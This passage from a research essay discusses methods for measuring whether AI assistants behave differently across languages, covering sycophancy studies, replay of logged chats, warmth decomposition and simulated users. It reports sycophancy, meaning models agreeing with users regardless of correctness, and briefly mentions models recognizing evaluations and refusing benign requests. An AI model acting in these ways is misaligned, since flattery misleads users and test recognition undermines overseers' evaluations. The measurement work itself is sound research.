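Research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right, bears more directly on rigor. Shah and Singh (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six models on 1.1 million cases in 38 languages. Sycophancy rose sharply in languages with little training data, on both harmless and safety-critical topics. This fits Anthropic's suggestion that training for consistent values works better where data is abundant. However, a model that has less knowledge in a language may also agree because it fails to detect the user's error. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) translated short opinions into five languages and found that agreement varied by language in three older models too.

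Changing the language can also shift tone in opposite directions for different models. In *The Shibboleth Effect*, Mehmetcik (2026) had six models act out an invented maritime dispute in ten games in English and ten in Turkish. On a scale from 0 to 1, threats and ultimatums rose from 0.645 in English to 0.765 in Turkish for Llama 4, but fell from 0.480 to 0.185 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model always played the same country, so the role may explain the contrast. The models also responded to one another, so each model's tone partly reflects what the others wrote. The Turkish briefing called one country's policy *Mavi Kıta*, which is closer to the name of a real Turkish doctrine, *Mavi Vatan*, than the English "Azure Continental doctrine" is. The Turkish version may therefore have led the models to draw on the real dispute.

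Developers run related tests before releasing a model. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic measured how often the model responded safely to harmful requests and how often it refused benign ones. In its July 2026 log study, Anthropic says its evaluations have found differences between languages in how Claude handles sensitive requests. The study does not report how large the differences were, how the language versions were matched, or whether the tests included paraphrases. Such differences are relevant to the scale from deference to caution, but a refusal rate is weak evidence of how warm ordinary advice is.

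### How far this supports the log findings

The main studies matched their requests with varying care:

| Study | Held fixed | Check that the versions matched | Rewording in the same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amayuelas and colleagues | Model, topic and pool of prompts | Two back-translation systems and a model judge, with human review unfinished | Synonyms for the stance, but no paraphrases of a whole prompt |
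| Chupilkin | Model, statements and settings | Automatic checks only | None, only exact repeats |
| Waight and colleagues | Model and question | Indirect, through questions about other subjects | None |
| Won and Hu | Model and question | Similarity after back-translation | None for the questions |

Imperfect translations could explain part of each result, but probably not all of it. To explain a result fully, translation errors would have to favor China only in questions about China, or match public opinion of Russia across dozens of countries. Some model effects therefore very likely exist, and the claim that assistants treat the same request alike in every language is hard to defend.

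This makes Anthropic's interpretation of its logs more plausible, but most of the evidence concerns a different kind of behavior. A model can learn from Chinese newspapers to praise China's government without learning to praise business plans. The political tests also don't examine conversational norms, which Anthropic suggested as one reason for warmth in Hindi.

The advice and sycophancy studies are more relevant, and their results are in the same direction as those from the logs. Models recommended confrontation more often in English, where Anthropic found Claude especially rigorous, and agreed with users more readily in languages with little data. But Won and Hu's figures average over 12 languages that include neither Hindi nor Russian. They also pool eight models, of which only Opus 4.6 was in Anthropic's sample.

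The size of the effect is even less certain than its direction. If Hindi replies in the logs were 0.20 standard deviations warmer than Russian ones, a model effect of 0.05 and one of 0.20 would both be consistent with these studies. With the smaller effect, differences between users would account for three quarters of the gap. To narrow the range, researchers would have to score the warmth of replies to the same everyday requests in Hindi and Russian.

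## Combining logs with paired tests

Deployment logs are full of everyday requests like these, but each request appears in only one language. A matched-pair audit supplies the missing version, usually for requests that researchers wrote or chose themselves. The two designs compare as follows:

| | Adjusted log | Matched-pair audit |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | Weighted gap among requests with the same recorded features, often over whole conversations | First-request gap for a chosen set of requests |
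| Key assumption | Users of the two languages do not differ in unrecorded ways that affect replies | Both versions make the same request |
| Typical failure | An unrecorded difference between users looks like a model effect | A translator's wording looks like a model effect |
| Realism | Real requests, reactions and follow-up messages | Often invented requests, with one reply each |
| Cost | Low per conversation once the log exists | High per request, because people have to translate and check it |
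| Privacy | Few people may read the conversations | No user data needed |

Researchers can combine the two designs by replay, sending a logged message to the model again with one feature changed. The log supplies realistic requests, and the new reply shows how the model would have responded under the other condition.

### Replaying chats under different names

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) used replay to test whether ChatGPT answers people differently depending on their names. "First-person" fairness means fairness to the user, rather than to someone the user asks about, such as a job applicant. ChatGPT may get a user's name from their profile or from Memory, which saves details from earlier chats. The researchers could therefore keep a message the same and change only the stored name, for example from Anthony to Melissa.

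The researchers drew on 1.1 million English messages from late 2023 and early 2024 and generated new replies with six models, using names typical of two genders and four racial groups. They replayed only the first message of each chat because users write later messages in response to earlier replies, and because a first message often makes sense on its own.

GPT-4o read two replies to the same message and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. For example, one user asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suggesting education projects to a woman and engineering projects to a man might count as a stereotype. But if both names got each kind of project half the time, a quarter of pairs would fit the stereotype and another quarter would reverse it. The researchers therefore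 subtracted the rate of reversed pairs from the rate of pairs that fit the stereotype. The reverse rate was about a tenth as large, so chance explained little of what GPT-4o flagged.

The results depended on the task. On random chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1%. The researchers sorted messages into 66 tasks in nine domains. On "write a story", the rate exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. Rates were about twice as high when the name came from Memory as when it came from the profile, so the effect of a signal can depend on where it appears.

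To check the labeller, the researchers had crowd workers rate small samples of replies to public messages:

| What the raters judged | Correlation between GPT-4o and the average human rating |
|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 |
| Asian–white stereotypes | 0.75 |
| Black–white stereotypes | 0.67 |
| Hispanic–white stereotypes | 0.34 |
| Which reply uses more technical terms | 0.67 |
| Which reply uses simpler language | 0.48 |

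The gender results are therefore more trustworthy than the racial ones. Warmth is probably more like the style judgments in the bottom rows than like gender stereotypes, so a labeller that does well on stereotypes would still need separate validation for warmth.

Researchers can also use replay to compare stages of training. Reinforcement learning trains a model on ratings of its replies. In four models, harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times as common before this stage as in the final version. But reinforcement learning may not always reduce bias. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that training which rewarded only helpfulness amplified differences between paired prompts. A similar before-and-after comparison in several languages would help test Anthropic's suggestion that training for consistent values works better in languages with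 more data.

### From names to new models

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 still includes the name test, as a first-person fairness evaluation. The company has also extended replay from comparing names to comparing models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes forecasts based on about 1.3 million conversations. The researchers delete the old model's last reply in a logged conversation, have the new model write a replacement, and count undesirable behaviors. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so for a behavior that occurred in 10 of 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that when rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction 92% of the time.

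Replaying logged chats also reduces the risk that a model recognizes a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed chats as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and almost 100% of some conventional tests. If the chats are translated, stiff wording could make the test easier to recognize.

In preliminary experiments on the frequency of undesirable behavior, OpenAI found no meaningful benefit from simulating several turns instead of one. Later turns could matter more for warmth, which may build up over a conversation as users respond to it.

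### When the change is a translation

Unlike swapping a name, translating a user's message replaces every word. In the ECE example, changing "5" to "some" was enough to give the two names the same distribution of projects. A translator makes many such wording choices in a single message, so replay needs the same second translations and paraphrases as any other set of paired prompts. *Macro* (2026) describes a similar problem in research that edits a text to find which features affect a model's decision. Edited texts produced by translation drifted so far from the source that they no longer isolated those features.

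Keeping the labeller impartial is also harder. When Eloundou and colleagues told GPT-4o which reply went to which group, it marked nearly any difference as a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. Hiding the groups reduced this error. But if one group's replies are in Hindi and the other's are in Russian, the language identifies the group unless the researcher first translates the replies into a common language.

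Privacy limits how well people can check the translations. Eloundou and colleagues showed crowd workers only messages from public datasets. Bilingual raters could likewise check translations of public messages, but the researcher would have to assume that the translation system works equally well on private messages.

The researcher also has to leave out messages with no usable translation. A request to translate a letter from Urdu into English, for example, makes little sense once the whole message is in English.

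A researcher can replay a later turn by translating the conversation up to that point, but the translation will carry over the tone of the earlier assistant replies. If a Hindi conversation has been affectionate, its Russian translation may lead the model to continue affectionately in Russian. The gap between the two languages at that turn would then be smaller than the gap between conversations held in Hindi or Russian from the start.

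### Weighting replay to the real mix of requests

A random sample of logged messages contains each kind of request in its real proportion. If the researcher tests mostly the kinds that are easy to translate, the results need weights. Let d(k) be the average gap that replay finds for requests of kind k, and w(k) the share of that kind in the mix of interest. Then:

weighted gap = Σ w(k) × d(k)

In the two-language example, advice makes up 60% of requests in A and 30% in B, and the rest ask for feedback. Suppose replay finds that first replies are warm more often in A, by 0.073 for advice and 0.013 for feedback:

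| Mix of requests | Advice | Feedback | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's users | 60% | 40% | 0.049 |
| B's users | 30% | 70% | 0.031 |
| Average of the two | 45% | 55% | 0.040 |
| Test set with mostly advice | 80% | 20% | 0.061 |

The decomposition of the log used the average mix, so the matching figure from replay is 0.04. An unweighted average from the mostly-advice test set would have been half as large again. The raw gap of 0.22 now has three parts:

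| Part of the gap | Size | How the researcher obtains it |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | 0.12 | From the shares and rates in the log |
| Model effect on first replies | 0.04 | From replay, weighted to the average mix |
| Unexplained | 0.06 | Different treatment in the log (0.10) minus the replay result (0.04) |

An analyst with only the log might have attributed the full 0.10 to the model. Replay also helps show where the unexplained part lies. The gap in the log was 0.10 for both kinds of request, which leaves 0.027 unexplained for advice and 0.087 for feedback. Feedback accounts for 0.55 × 0.087 = 0.048 of the 0.06 unexplained overall. The researcher might start by checking whether users of A submit better plans and essays.

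With 1,000 conversations per language, the 0.10 has a standard error of 0.022. If the researcher replays 500 messages and a fifth of them get a warm reply in only one language, the 0.04 has a standard error of 0.020. If the two errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the unexplained part runs from about 0 to 0.12. With 15,500 conversations per language, as in Anthropic's study, the interval would still run from 0.02 to 0.10. At that size, replaying more messages would narrow it much more than enlarging the log.

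### What the unexplained part may contain

Unrecorded differences between users are one possible source. To measure them, the researcher can replay messages in both directions, translating A's messages into B and B's into A. Suppose the rates of warm first replies are:

| | Reply in A | Reply in B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from A's users | 0.620 | 0.571 |
| Messages from B's users | 0.461 | 0.430 |

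Only the language changes within each row. The differences are 0.049 and 0.031, so the model effect is again 0.04 on average. The differences within each column, where only the messages change, are 0.159 and 0.141. Their average, 0.15, is the user-population effect on first replies. The two effects add up to the raw gap in first replies, 0.620 − 0.430 = 0.19.

The column comparison uses entire messages rather than labels, so it includes differences in polish, confidence or affection that a label such as "feedback" omits. If the kind of request accounts for 0.12 of the 0.15, these differences between requests of the same kind account for the other 0.03. Using equal numbers of messages from each language also cancels the effect of translated wording out of the 0.04, provided that effect is the same in both languages.

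The gap is 0.22 over whole conversations and 0.19 in first replies, so later turns would account for the remaining 0.03. Part of that 0.03 could still come from the model, because users react to its first reply.

Nuance lost in translation can shift part of the gap from one component to another. Suppose people writing in A often use a familiar pronoun that prompts warm replies from the assistant, but translations from B omit it. Replaying B's messages in A will then produce cooler replies than A's users normally receive. This makes the estimated model effect too small and assigns the missing warmth to another component.

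Labeller error often affects the 0.04 model effect rather than the unexplained 0.06. If the labeller overstates warmth in A by 0.02 in both the log and the replay, the bias cancels when the analyst subtracts one estimate from the other. The unexplained part stays at 0.06, but half of the estimated model effect is labeller error. The error changes the unexplained part only if it differs between the two datasets, for example because the labeller judges long conversations differently from single replies. Replaying messages with the labeller from Anthropic's study would therefore not show whether that labeller is biased between languages.

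These errors can also have opposite signs. An unexplained part of zero would therefore not prove that the analyst had accounted for everything.

### Bilingual users and assigned languages

Some people write to an assistant in more than one language. Comparing the same person's Hindi and English conversations removes stable differences between people, such as profession and temperament, but not differences between occasions, because people choose a language partly to suit the subject.

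In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) found that language choice varied with topic among 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba, where many people speak Dutch, English, Spanish and Papiamentu, a local creole. Each student had two five-minute conversations with a chatbot, one about university life and one about local food and culture. English dominated both, but the share of messages in Papiamentu or Spanish was 15% in the university conversation and 24% in the cultural one. If a person writes about family mostly in Hindi and about work mostly in English, a difference between the topics can look like a difference between the languages, even when the analyst compares only that person's own conversations. The analyst still has to hold the topic constant, and the result covers only people who use both languages.

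A researcher can remove users' choice of language by assigning it at random. Bilingual volunteers each bring a problem of their own, and a coin toss decides which language they write in. On average, the two groups then have the same problems and personalities. Volunteers may still express themselves differently in each language, perhaps more formally in the one they use at school, so the comparison measures that difference as well as the model effect. Replaying each volunteer's first message in translation would help to separate the two.

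Random assignment requires many conversations to detect a small gap between languages. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) includes a controlled study in which 110 participants talked to a chatbot weekly for four weeks, producing 386 transcripts. If half of all replies were warm, 386 independent conversations split evenly between two languages would give a 90% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.16 in the share of warm replies. Detecting a gap of 0.04 with the same probability would require about 3,300 conversations per language. Some volunteers will also switch languages, which shrinks the measured gap. If a tenth of each group writes in the other language, a true gap of 0.04 will appear as 0.032.

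Few people speak both Hindi and Russian, so a researcher could recruit Hindi–English and Russian–English bilinguals, measure each group's gap relative to English, and subtract one gap from the other. This assumes that the Hindi–English gap would be the same for the problems the Russian speakers brought, and vice versa.

### Simulated users

Simulated users could hold any number of conversations in any language at little cost. A researcher would give a language model the same goal and personality in Hindi and Russian and let it respond to each of the assistant's replies. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) proposes a related approach for dialects, generating equivalent messages as needed instead of reusing old text. Generating messages this way makes multi-turn tests possible, but the results depend on how closely the simulated users resemble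 real ones.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (January 2026) compared simulated customers with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. All of them asked the same AI agent in English for help with online shopping tasks. Changing only the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

The researchers also measured how far the agent's success rate with simulated customers differed from its rate with people, averaged over levels of difficulty. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the average difference was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English and 18.9 points for both Indian participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English. Each group had about 40 people, so the exact ranking is uncertain. But a simulator that imitates some groups better than others could create a gap between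 languages, just as a biased labeller could.

The simulated customers were also too polite. Words such as "please" and "thank you" appeared in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% of people's messages. This is a serious problem for research on warmth, because an assistant may well reply more warmly to a polite user. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling simulators to be less polite could reduce the mismatch for some groups.

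*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban et al., 2026) compares 24 user simulators with real English conversations from WildChat. On a scale where 0 means identical behavior, two groups of real users differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The best simulators differed from real users by 0.246 on coding and 0.411 on writing. They imitated what people ask for better than how people communicate.

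Neither study tested other languages, where the simulators could be better or worse. At present, researchers can use simulated users to find behavior that appears only in later turns, then look for it in real conversations. Simulated users are too unreliable to estimate a gap of a few percentage points.

### What outsiders can study

An outside researcher can replay only messages that someone has released or donated. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested how well public messages substitute for private ones. They replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the rates of 19 undesirable behaviors with those in ChatGPT's own traffic. The rates from the replays were typically within a factor of three of the rates in real traffic. In OpenAI's related comparison, the average error was a factor of 2.44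 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data.

That accuracy is enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones, but it gives little assurance about a gap of 0.04. Errors might partly cancel in a comparison between languages, but neither analysis tested this. The WildChat conversations also date from 2023 and 2024, and about two thirds of the sampled ones had at most two user messages. Their brevity hardly matters for replaying first messages, but it leaves little material for studying later turns.

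Donated conversations can be more recent and more personal, but donors choose what to share. *When Chatbots Accommodate* started with 553 transcripts donated by users of two companion chatbots and kept 145 after excluding unsuitable role-play and very short conversations.

Anthropic's 2026 pilot with groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR offered a third kind of access. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* reports that each group used Anthropic Insights to apply its own questions to about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only categories and percentages. They could not read the conversations to check the answers, so they first tried their questions on WildChat. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use.

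In the Oxford group's early results, warm replies and positive users tended to appear in the same conversations. Warm replies may cheer people up, cheerful people may get warmer replies, or both. Percentages for whole conversations can't distinguish these explanations, but separate labels for the opening message and the first reply would help.

### What a provider could publish

A company that runs an assistant could let outsiders perform the full decomposition without releasing any messages:

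| Published figure | What outsiders could do with it |
|---|---|
| Number of conversations of each kind in each language | Calculate composition and weight their own audits |
| Rates of warm first replies and warm whole conversations, by kind and language | Split the raw gap and see how much arises after the first reply |
| Replay results by kind, with translation in both directions | Estimate the model effect and the user-population effect on first replies |
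| Share of messages with no usable translation | Judge how much of the log the estimate covers |
| The labeller's error rates in each language | Correct the rates of warmth |

Anthropic could calculate some of these figures from existing labels, because its 20-language study recorded the task, topic and values in each conversation. It would have to publish rates for each kind of request within each language, because the overall mix of requests and the overall rate of warmth are not enough. In the example, suppose outsiders knew only that advice made up 60% of requests in A and 30% in B, and that the overall rates of warmth were 0.64 and 0.42. Those totals would also fit an assistant that replied warmly to 64% of each kind of request in A and 42% of each kind in B. Composition would then explain none of the 0.22 gap, instead of 0.12.

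Detailed tables can threaten privacy. In its pilot, Anthropic withheld any category, or combination of categories, with too few users, and it plans to raise the minimum substantially. Readers can still sometimes work out a hidden number. If a table covers 100 conversations and lists 70% in one category and 29% in another, the remaining conversation must be in a third. With about 15,500 conversations per language, sorting each language's conversations into 66 tasks would leave an average of 235 per task, and far fewer for rare tasks, while sorting them into ten broad kinds would leave an average of 1,550 per kind.

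Broad categories protect privacy but hide more differences between users. The four averages from two-way replay avoid this trade-off for first replies because they require no categories. The company would have to run the replay itself, since outsiders cannot see the messages. It could also run the replay on WildChat and publish both results, in line with Sheahan and Carroll's suggestion that AI companies validate public datasets against private ones. Outside researchers could then repeat the WildChat test and see how closely its results match those from the company's own traffic in each language.
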